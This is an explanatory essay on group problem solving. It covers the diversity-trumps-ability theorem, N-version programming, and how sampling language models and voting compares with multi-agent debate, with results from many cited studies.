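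Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, showed that the theorem, by then widely cited, is false as originally stated. If two solutions have equal value, solvers can move back and forth between them without ever improving. Ruling out ties saves the theorem, but Thompson argued that what remains is trivial. She illustrated this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws almost certainly produce a group that includes all six solvers, while the best fifty of 10,000 throws are almost certainly all copies of the best solver. It isn't surprising that the first group wins, and the comparison doesn't match real hiring, where an employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant.

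*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) defends the theorem, calling Thompson's criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to its validity, though it credits her for pointing out the importance of randomisation. Hong and Page had already warned that the top solvers are identical only in the simple version they presented, and would be merely similar in a more general one. Romaniega sides with Thompson and objects to the premise that copies add nothing, since a hundred copies of a great mathematician could at least divide up the work. In the example above, Solvers 2 and 3 together reach c from a, b or c, for an average of 0.81, compared with Solver 1's 0.75. Romaniega is therefore wrong, by the theorem's own measure, to say that a team without Solver 1 can't outperform it, and a diverse group's win doesn't always depend on including the best solver.

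Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which solvers looked for high values among 2,000 random numbers between 0 and 100 arranged in a circle. Each solver could look ahead by three fixed distances, such as 1, 4 and 11 places. With distances of up to 20 places, the ten best solvers averaged 93.5 as a group, and ten random solvers averaged 96.1. Individual solvers hardly differed in ability, so choosing them at random lowered the group's average ability only slightly. In one run with distances of up to 12, the best solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3.

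Thompson reproduced Hong and Page's result but attributed it to randomness rather than diversity. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing solvers' lists of distances position by position. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible score on this measure, they did worse than the median random group.

The solvers she listed from one run suggest a more specific explanation. The ten best used only ten different distances between them, while a sample group of ten random solvers used nineteen of a possible twenty. A group gets stuck only where none of its distances leads to a higher number, so the random group had far fewer places to get stuck. The official diversity score doesn't measure this, because it counts two solvers as completely different if they use the same three distances in a suitably different order, even though they get stuck in the same places.

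This supports Hong and Page's basic idea that a group benefits from members who fail in different places, but it doesn't show how much ability the group should give up to get them. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated the models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

The theorem can't apply to the board's choice if the only options are approving and rejecting the trial. Solvers never leave the better option, so with only two options, an imperfect solver is one that stays at the worse one. All the solvers would then stay there, which contradicts the premise that some solver can always move on. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) warns more generally that informal statements of the theorem are inaccurate. The theorem fits a search for a better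 trial design more closely, provided that everyone can tell which of two designs is better. People arguing about values often disagree about that.

### Do independent programmers make independent mistakes?

Software engineers once hoped to get independent errors by having people work separately. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voting mechanism compares the outputs. If three programs fail independently, two should very rarely fail at once.

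Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and the students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

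Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 127 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so sharing a university didn't explain them. The specification didn't seem to be responsible either. Some mistakes were easy to make. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in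 borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision.

Voting would still have reduced failures about nineteenfold. An average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, while the published counts imply that at least two programs in a randomly chosen set of three would fail together on about 37. If failures had been independent, that number would have been about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of more than thirty.

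Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not extend to other programs, and that using more versions might achieve the required reliability. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

Some systems treated disagreement between programs as a warning sign instead of settling it by vote. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. On the railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs gave different results. This approach doesn't require anyone to know which program is right, but it can't catch a mistake that both programs make.

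Knight and Leveson suggested that chance might not provide enough diversity, and that software engineers might have to look for common failures and design against them, as hardware engineers do. Their question has become practical again because language models can write extra versions cheaply. The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with producing many versions from one specification. Knight and Leveson's 27 students had different teachers and work experience, whereas 27 programs written by one model all come from the same weights.

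## What is gained by sampling one model many times and voting?

Self-consistency samples one model many times and returns the most common answer. The temperature has to be above zero so that the samples can differ, but they can still make the same mistakes because they come from the same weights. To count the answers, the software extracts the final answer from each reasoning trace, for example by looking for the words "The answer is".

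Suppose the hospital asks how many 60-tablet bottles a patient needs in order to take three tablets a day for eight weeks. Ten samples might come out like this:

| Final answer | Samples | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 168 tablets fill 2.8 bottles, so round up; or a bottle lasts 20 days, so 56 days need 3 |
| 2.8 | 2 | Doesn't round |
| 2 | 2 | Rounds down |
| 1 | 2 | Assumes one tablet a day |

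When there are many possible answers, the correct one can win without a majority because it only has to be more common than each wrong one. Four votes out of ten are enough if no wrong answer gets more than three. Condorcet's theorem concerns a choice between two options, where a voter has to be right more than half the time. Wang and colleagues expected the correct answer to be the most common one in many cases, because different correct lines of reasoning end at the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time, which would produce about twelve correct answers in forty samples. The correct answer wins easily if the other 28 are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, but it loses if sixteen of them contain the same mistake.

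### The original result

In 2022 Wang and colleagues tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. PaLM got 56.5% right when it always picked the most likely token. Voting over forty samples raised its score to 74.4%, a gain of 17.9 percentage points. The gain was only 1.7 points on a test of common sense, and the weakest of the four models tested improved on GSM8K only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Voting also took about forty times as much computation as generating a single answer, so the experiment didn't show that voting was the best use of that computation.

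GSM8K is now much too easy to tell good models apart. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) reports that Ministral 3 8B, an open model with a small fraction of PaLM's parameters, scored 90.7% on a subset of it with a single answer per problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% even on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

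The same Ministral model did much worse with a vote. Voting over three samples at a temperature of 0.7 got 74.7% of the 150 questions right. It missed 27 that the single answer had got right and gained only three. Hu and colleagues think the temperature was too high for arithmetic, since some samples contained garbled sums. Each sample was also limited to a third of the length allowed for the single answer. Randomness can make individual samples worse, and a vote has to make up for that before it improves on the most likely answer.

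### How much a vote adds to a reasoning model

Newer experiments used reasoning models and harder tests. The table combines results from *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025). HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, and MATH-500 is an easier set of competition problems.

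| Model | Test | Single answer | Vote | Samples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2025 | 46.0% | 56.4% | 8 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 512 | Fu and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 512 | Fu and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 512 | Fu and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MATH-500 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 15 | Loo |

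(In Loo's experiment a second model picked the most consistent answer, instead of a program counting votes.)

A vote can still add ten points or more when a test is hard for a reasoning model, but it adds little when the model already gets nearly everything right. These models all date from 2025 and are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. The same pattern probably holds for newer models on whatever problems are still hard for them. Voting can take a lot of computation. Fu and colleagues calculate that raising Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on the thirty questions of AIME 2025 takes 511 extra traces per question, or about 100 million extra tokens in total.

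Reasoning also makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights identical. He drew eight samples per question and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the rate rose from 38% without reasoning to 51% with it. The rate rose in all ten combinations of model and test. It also rose in the nine combinations where he could repeat the comparison using only questions the model had trouble with in both conditions.

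Reasoning therefore reduces the variation among samples that voting relies on, but it also makes the model right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. In a wider comparison of eight models on MATH-500, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. This removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, and the reasoning models gained less because they had fewer errors to begin with.

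### When voting makes things worse

As the number of samples grows, the vote becomes more likely to select the answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 30% of the time and one particular wrong option 45% of the time. Taking a vote over 64 samples lowers its accuracy on that question from 30% to less than 10%.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting hurts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. For two small models without reasoning training, a vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because the gains were fewer but larger. The percentages of questions hurt overstate the harm, since they include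 questions on which the model was almost never right and had little accuracy to lose. Still, a rising average can hide a lot of harm. Bahuguna also tried to predict which questions to vote on, using signals that take little compute, such as agreement among the first eight samples, but none of the rules did meaningfully better than voting on every question.

Voting also requires a program that can tell when two answers match. If a model drafts a consent form for the drug trial many times, the wording will differ each time, so no version will be the most common. Even in mathematics, a program that compares answers character by character will split the vote between 1/2 and 0.5. Wang and colleagues thought voting could extend to free text, given a good way to measure whether two texts agree.

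The third limit is that a vote can miss a correct answer that is among the samples. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 competition questions to three open reasoning models. A majority vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, while at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. A perfect judge of the samples would therefore correct 43% of the wrong votes. No method of choosing among the samples could correct the other 57%, because none of the samples in those cases has the right answer.

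Ma and Zhang then looked for better answers outside the original samples. They drew eight more samples and replaced the winner if at least six agreed on a different answer, which almost never happened. When the model instead wrote eight programs to calculate the answer, the same rule corrected about 2.6 wrong votes per 100 questions and changed no correct ones. This fits the idea that a different method may avoid a mistake that more attempts of the same kind tend to repeat, though the experiment doesn't prove that running the code made the difference.

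### What has replaced the plain vote

A plain vote gives every sample the same weight. DeepConf, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, uses the model's own probabilities to pick the better ones. At each position in a trace it takes the k most probable tokens and calculates

confidence = −(log p₁ + … + log pₖ) / k

DeepConf measures a model's confidence at each token as the negative average log-probability of the k most likely tokens. This score is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, because the others then have large negative logarithms. With k = 2, an even split scores 0.69 and a 99:1 split scores 2.31. DeepConf averages these scores over a stretch of text, such as the last 2,048 tokens. It can then keep only the most confident 10% of the traces and take a vote weighted by confidence.

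On AIME 2025, DeepConf raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 97.0% with a plain vote of 512 samples to 99.9%, a gain of less than one question on a thirty-question test. On HMMT 2025, the same setting lowered that model's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9% and left Qwen3-32B's almost unchanged, but raised a smaller DeepSeek model's from 69.6% to 83.9%. DeepConf can also save computation. It completes sixteen traces to set a confidence threshold, abandons any later trace that falls below it, and stops sampling once the answers agree strongly enough. This reduced token use by up to 84.7%, which may be more useful than the gains in accuracy.

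The filtering seems to matter more than the weighting. When Fu and colleagues kept all the traces and weighted them by average confidence, accuracy hardly changed. Althoubi tested seven kinds of weighting with eight samples each, and none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. In one of the models he tested, high confidence in an answer predicted that it was right when reasoning was switched off, but wrong when reasoning was switched on.

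Another approach is to have a model read all the samples and write a final answer. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, AggLM, to do this. Most of its training examples were cases in which the majority was wrong, with some easier ones mixed in. It could adopt one of eight solutions or combine parts of several. On AIME 2025, with solutions from a model of the same size, the results were:

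| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 35.7% |
| Highest score from a reward model | 40.3% |
| Untrained model reads all eight | 44.9% |
| Plain vote | 45.9% |
| AggLM reads all eight | 50.0% |
| At least one of the eight is right | 61.4% |

AggLM's advantage over the vote was largest when the samples disagreed most. But a model that reads eight solutions also gets another chance to solve the problem, which could explain some of the improvement. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, separated the effect of reading solutions from that of the extra attempt by asking an untrained model either to read four candidate solutions or to solve the problem again without them.

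| Correct candidates | Reads the candidates | Solves afresh | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When every candidate was wrong, reading them made the model less accurate. The model also wrote only about a fifth as much as when it started afresh, so it may have relied on the candidates instead of working through the problem. Reading solutions to other problems lowered accuracy too, which suggests that the content of the wrong answers wasn't the only cause. With one correct candidate, reading seemed to help a lot, though the result did not pass the study's statistical test. With two or more correct candidates, voting did at least as well as reading and required no further writing by the model. The study covers one small model and sixty problems, and a model trained for the task might handle bad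 candidates better.

Delegation is a third alternative. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) divides 128 samples into sixteen groups of eight, and each group votes for its most common answer. A unanimous group keeps its whole vote, while a group split four to four keeps about 64% and passes the rest to groups with similar reasoning text. Those groups may pass part of it on again, until every fraction of a vote has reached an answer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, this raised a small model's accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. At least one group had the right answer on 44.7% of the questions. The whole gain came from letting uncertain groups give up part of their vote, and choosing the recipients more carefully added nothing.

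### Parallel thinking in commercial systems

AI companies now sell versions of this idea. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025), Google describes a mode that uses "advanced parallel reasoning to explore multiple hypotheses simultaneously". Google credits this reasoning for scores of 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and 45.1% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* compares an earlier version to self-consistency, but reports that Google added reinforcement learning to help the model use its parallel lines of thought. The model also gets more time to think, so the scores alone can't show how much the parallel reasoning contributes.

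Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* describes a later update as suited to research problems that often lack a single correct solution. Counting votes can't settle those, so something has to evaluate or combine the drafts. OpenAI leaves some of that work to the user. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users* reports that in October 2026 the company introduced a GPT-6 Pro feature that sends one request to several agents at once and lets the user inspect their results.

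### Does a split vote mean the model has conflicting viewpoints?

The twenty-six samples that recommend approving the drug trial and the fourteen that recommend rejecting it are all draws from the same probabilities, not the views of two factions within the model. If the software reran one of the fourteen, the new sample would probably recommend approval. Drawing more samples would only measure the split more precisely.

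An individual sample can still appear very confident. In one of Bahuguna's models, samples that disagreed with the most common answer typically gave their chosen option hundreds of millions of times the probability of the next one. By the time the model chose an option, the trace had already reached a conclusion. A different random choice early in the trace could have led the same model to the opposite conclusion with equal confidence.

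I would therefore not count a plain vote as internal pluralism. The samples differ by chance, they never respond to one another, and no position carries over to the next question. A model that reads all the samples comes closer, because it can weigh the reasons for conflicting answers in one context. But it keeps those answers only until it has written its own, and Farmanfarmaian's experiment suggests that reading them can make it perform worse.

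## Does debate between copies of a model beat a vote?

In multi-agent debate, copies of a model, called agents, first answer separately, as in self-consistency. They then read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over a few rounds. The standard procedure ends with a vote.

Suppose three agents work out how many bottles of tablets a patient needs. Two answer 1 because they assume one tablet a day instead of three, and the third correctly answers 3. A vote returns 1. In a debate, the two may correct their answers after seeing the third agent's calculation, or the third may drop its answer because the other two agree. Debate beats a vote on the first answers only if it overturns wrong majorities more often than right ones.

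Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2023 in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, inspired by Minsky's society of mind. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports that Du's team found significant gains over a single answer with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies. Also in 2023, Tian Liang and colleagues proposed a more adversarial version, in which agents take opposing sides and another agent judges. According to Julia Hu and colleagues, Liang's team worried that models quickly settle on one solution unless something makes them diverge.

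Comparing debate with a single answer doesn't show what the discussion contributed. Three agents answering in three rounds produce nine answers, and a vote over nine separate samples would probably have beaten a single answer too.

### Why debate might change nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers. Five agents answered questions from seven tests, and the researchers took a vote before and after discussion. The table shows average accuracy for two small open models.

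| Method | Answers per question | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote before any discussion | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate beat a single answer in three of the four cases, but a vote on the first answers beat debate in all four, using at most a third as many answers.

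To explain this, Choi and colleagues use a model in which an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. In an example with three agents, each agent's urn starts with ten balls, six for the right answer and four for a wrong one. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it is right with probability 0.6. It then reads all three answers, including its own, and adds a ball of the matching colour for each. On average 1.8 of the answers are right, so the urn goes from 6 right balls out of 10 to an average of 7.8 out of 13, which is still 0.6.

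The same thing happens with any numbers. If an urn holds s balls, a share p of them right, and the agent reads n answers that are each right with probability p, then

expected new belief = (s × p + n × p) / (s + n) = p

A single debate can still go well or badly. If all three first answers are right, each agent's belief rises to 9/13, or 69%, and if all three are wrong, it falls to 6/13, or 46%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the rises and falls cancel. Since the agents have all read the same answers, they still share one belief, and the same argument applies to the next round. Mathematicians call a process like this, such as a gambler's money in a fair game, a martingale.

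The result holds only if the peers an agent reads believe in the right answer, on average, exactly as strongly as the agent does. An agent tends to improve if those peers are better informed than it is, and to get worse if they are less informed.

Even if belief stays constant, debate can make the vote worse. In the urn example, a vote on the three first answers is right 64.8% of the time, compared with 64.6% after one round of debate. Accuracy falls slightly because the agents have read the same messages, which makes their errors more alike. The loss grows if they give more weight to what they read. If each urn started with the weight of one ball instead of ten, in the same proportions, the vote after one round would be right less than 63% of the time.

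The results fit the general pattern in the table, though one is worse than the theory predicts. On 100 simple sums, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81% with a single answer, 99% with a vote, 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after three. Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed essentially flat across rounds, but if debate doesn't change the agents' expected accuracy, the group shouldn't score that far below a single agent.

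The theory also suggests improving debate by biasing it towards correct answers. As an idealised test, Choi and colleagues froze every agent as soon as it gave the correct answer. This raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50% to 68%, but this method requires knowing the answer in advance. A practical version lets agents keep their answer if it matches the previous round's majority. With two rounds of debate, this version raised the average over the seven tests from 73.3% to 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% from a vote without debate.

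### When a good argument can win

An agent in the urn model adds one ball for each answer it reads, however good or bad the reasoning behind it. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Tianyu Hu, Zhen Tan and colleagues (2025) instead treat each response as evidence about how to interpret the question. In their model, an agent considers several interpretations and multiplies the probability of each by how well every response fits it.

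Suppose an agent is undecided about whether the tablet question describes three tablets a day or one. Two responses each fit the wrong interpretation twice as well as the right one. The third quotes the dose and fits the right interpretation ten times as well. The agent multiplies ½ × ½ × 10 and gets 2.5, so it considers the right interpretation two and a half times as likely as the wrong one, even though two of the three responses favored the wrong one. Supporters of debate hope for this result. But if the third response had fitted the right interpretation only three times as well, the product would have been 0.75 and the agent would have favored the wrong interpretation.

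Tianyu Hu and colleagues prove that debate is more accurate than the first vote under these main assumptions:

- The right interpretation fits the question best and is the most likely to produce the right answer.
- No agent rules it out from the start.
- Once the interpretation is fixed, the agents' responses are independent of one another.
- At least one of the first responses fits the right interpretation better than any other.

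The independence assumption is hard to accept for copies of one model, and the paper acknowledges that it may fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases. The last assumption excludes questions on which every agent makes the same mistake. The theorem compares debate only with the vote before it, so it doesn't show whether a larger vote would have done as well.

The two theories therefore agree more than they seem to. Whether debate helps depends on whether any agent gives a good reason and whether the others can recognise it. If agents only count how many others support each answer, the urn model is roughly correct.

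The experiments in the same paper don't settle whether debate beats a vote. They compared a debate of up to ten rounds among seven agents with a vote over seven samples. Debate did better in 15 of 22 combinations of model and test, the vote did better in six, and one was a tie. Most of the gaps were no larger than the margin of error. Debate's largest gain was about four points, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a test of judging other answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, debate scored nearly eight points lower than the vote on a reasoning test. On one of the tests, most groups were unanimous by the second round, with all seven agents right or all seven wrong.

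### Debate against a vote with the same budget

Ferreira and colleagues ran what seems to be the most thorough comparison so far. They tested 23 open models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, and compared each debate with a vote that used the same number of answers. A debate with three agents and three rounds was therefore compared with a vote over nine separate samples. The last column of the table shows a debate in which each agent had to adopt a persona.

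| Test | Single answer | Debate | Vote over nine | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sums | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |

Debate beat a single answer clearly on three of the tests. Against nine samples it tied on three and lost on CommonsenseQA.

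Debate also used more tokens and took 1.6 times as long. The agents wrote only about 6% more text than the nine samples, but they had to read one another's answers in every round, which brought the total to 3.4 times as many tokens. Models process text they read more efficiently than text they write, so debate used less than 3.4 times the computing resources.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate with voting at six token budgets. Accuracy stayed close to 94% throughout, and the difference ranged from 0.4 points in favour of voting to 0.7 in favour of debate, always within the margin of error. The paper also compared debate with a single line of reasoning that used as many tokens. Debate was more accurate in all four cases, by 0.2 to 9.9 points, but voting achieved the same advantage without any exchange of messages. For these small models, several attempts worked better than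 one longer attempt, but reading the other attempts added no measurable benefit.

Debate corrects some mistakes. In Ferreira and colleagues' transcripts, agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly two to one, so debate isn't exactly a fair game. Groups of copies of one model overturned 42.9% of the wrong majorities they started with, and groups of different models overturned 63.7%. Debate still doesn't beat the vote, probably because six extra samples also overturn many of the wrong majorities among the first three. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In one set of mixed groups, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed flat.

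The persona experiment tests internal pluralism more directly, because it tried to make the agents differ. Ferreira and colleagues wrote fifty extreme personas, such as a Zen master who communicates in koans, and for each model picked the three that were furthest apart in its internal representations. These groups did worse than a plain debate. A second experiment compared eleven groups for each model, ranging from three nearly identical personas to three very different ones. The nearly identical ones did worst, at 4.3 points below plain debate on GSM8K and 7.3 below on CommonsenseQA, which showed that the problem was not personas too different to understand one another. Playing any role seems to lower these models' accuracy, and variety seems to recover a little of the loss.

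More varied personas also didn't make the agents' first answers disagree more often. The persona instruction changed how agents wrote without giving them different opinions about the answer, so designs that assign roles may not create different viewpoints. Personas did less harm in stronger models. In the largest model tested, Llama 4 Scout, groups with personas beat the matched vote on two tests, though this result comes from only one model.

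A technical problem may have distorted other negative results about debate. Transcripts grow with every round, and some reasoning models write so much that the context has no room left for an answer. The software then records an empty answer and marks it wrong. Before Ferreira and colleagues noticed this, debate appeared to lose to voting by an average of 1.8 points in one of their comparisons. After they gave the affected models more room, the difference was 0.06 points.

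### How agents lose right answers

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) looked more closely at what goes wrong in these debates. They ran three-round debates among ten agents, using three small models, on two difficult tests. GSM-Hard replaces the numbers in school math problems with large, unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard contains questions on subjects such as college physics and accounting.

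The debate experiment included two controls. In the first, self-correction, each agent saw only its own previous answer and could revise it. In the second, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra context alone changes the results. Both controls ended with a vote, as the debate did.

| Model | Test | Single answer | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
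| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate did worse than self-correction in all six rows, though the differences for Llama could be chance. It also used between two and three and a half times as many tokens. In five rows, agents did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading about their own. (That text was still competent reasoning, so it may have helped by demonstrating useful arithmetic or formatting.)

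Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways in which debates fail. The first is conformity, in which agents adopt the majority's answer because it is the majority's, not because of the arguments for it. Agents adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. With Qwen on GSM-Hard, the rate was nearly as high when an agent saw only two others (69.4%) as when it saw all nine (73.4%). These figures include cases where a good argument persuaded the agent, so they are an upper limit on conformity.

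In the second kind of failure, called contextual fragility, reading other agents' work disrupts an agent's own. On GSM-Hard, Ministral agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' work. Agreement within the group was lower than under self-correction, so conformity doesn't explain this. Qwen agents on the same test abandoned a right answer only 6.9% of the time and corrected a wrong one 18.8% of the time.

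The third failure is that the final vote discards a right answer that some agent still holds. On GSM-Hard, Ministral's groups contained at least one right answer on 53.0% of problems but chose it on only 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. Plain votes lose right answers in the same way. The paper doesn't report this gap for the controls, so it's unclear how much of the loss comes from the debate.

Bertalanič and Fortuna call conformity the strongest predictor of this gap, but their own figures suggest the opposite. On both tests, the model with the lowest rate of conformity had the largest gap, and the model with the highest rate had the smallest. This makes sense, because a group that converges on one answer has few others left to discard. Conformity does harm earlier, when agents switch from right answers to wrong ones.

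The design may also have put debate at a disadvantage. Agents saw at most 140 tokens of each other's reasoning, roughly a hundred words, and could write only 350 tokens per turn on GSM-Hard. If debate works because good arguments lead agents to change their answers, cutting those arguments short removes much of its benefit.

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, created conflicts deliberately by giving one of three agents a short false passage that supported a wrong answer. On questions of moral judgement, debate was then 7 to 12 points less accurate than a vote over three separate samples, one of which had read the same passage. In the vote, the other two samples simply outnumber the misinformed one, but in a debate it can persuade them. It had no special power to persuade, though. Agents who disagreed with it adopted its answer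 no more often than they adopted that of any other dissenter, and it did more harm because it dissented more often. (When most of the group had read the false passage, debate often beat the vote, a case that belongs with groups whose members hold different facts.)

If the majority drowns out the other agents, changing what the agents read might help. In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a model that filters responses between rounds, picking those that differ most from one another and from the majority. If two agents answer A and one answers B, the two that chose A see only the argument for B, while the one that chose B sees everything. The agents also see the majority answer and a measure of how confident each response was. Averaged across six tests, this method beat a plain vote by 1 to 6 points for all four models tested, and it also beat ordinary debate for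 all four. This is one of the better results for debate, but it isn't clear that the methods compared used the same amount of computation, and the largest model had only 8 billion parameters.

### What about stronger models?

Most of this evidence comes from models far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Ferreira and colleagues chose weaker models because one that already gets nearly everything right leaves little for debate to improve. That is a good reason not to test frontier models on school mathematics, but harder problems that they still fail would make a fair test.

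The somewhat larger models in these studies show little difference between debate and a vote. Choi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on GSM8K with a vote and 94.0% with debate. Becker and colleagues tested open models of up to 120 billion parameters. When no model had been given a false passage, debate and a vote over three samples were statistically indistinguishable in 16 of 18 comparisons.

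Some tentative evidence favors debate. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only commercial model that Tianyu Hu and colleagues tested, did better with debate than with a vote on all six tests, by 0.8 to 4.1 points. A stronger model may be better at telling a good argument from a popular one, which Hu and colleagues' theory requires. But the debates could run for up to ten rounds, while the vote used only seven samples, so extra computation could explain the gains. None of these studies includes a matched comparison on a 2026 frontier model, and I wouldn't assume the results for small models carry over.

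### Can a system tell when a debate will help?

If debate helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could save money and perhaps gain accuracy by debating only when that is likely to help. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) base such a system on the two theories in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. They argue that debate among equals is neutral, as in the urn model, but can correct mistakes when one side has something informative to add.

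In Yoa and colleagues' system, one agent, the leader, first answers alone. If the model's probabilities for the tokens of its answer are high enough, the system stops. Otherwise, a second agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still uncertain, another agent offers support, and the system can finally consult an expert. Only the leader reads the others' messages, which takes less computation than having every agent read all the messages. On average, the system used about 1.3 times as much computation as a single answer, and Yoa and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of full debate.

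They also prove a minimum for the gain over the leader's first answer:

gain ≥ (share of uncertain questions) × (chance that a consulted agent has a good lead) × (improvement when it does)

If the leader is uncertain about 30% of questions, half of the consultations produce a good lead, and a good lead raises the chance of a right answer by 20 percentage points, then accuracy rises by at least 3 percentage points. The proof assumes that a consultation without a good lead does no harm on average, which the experiments on conformity and fragility give reason to doubt.

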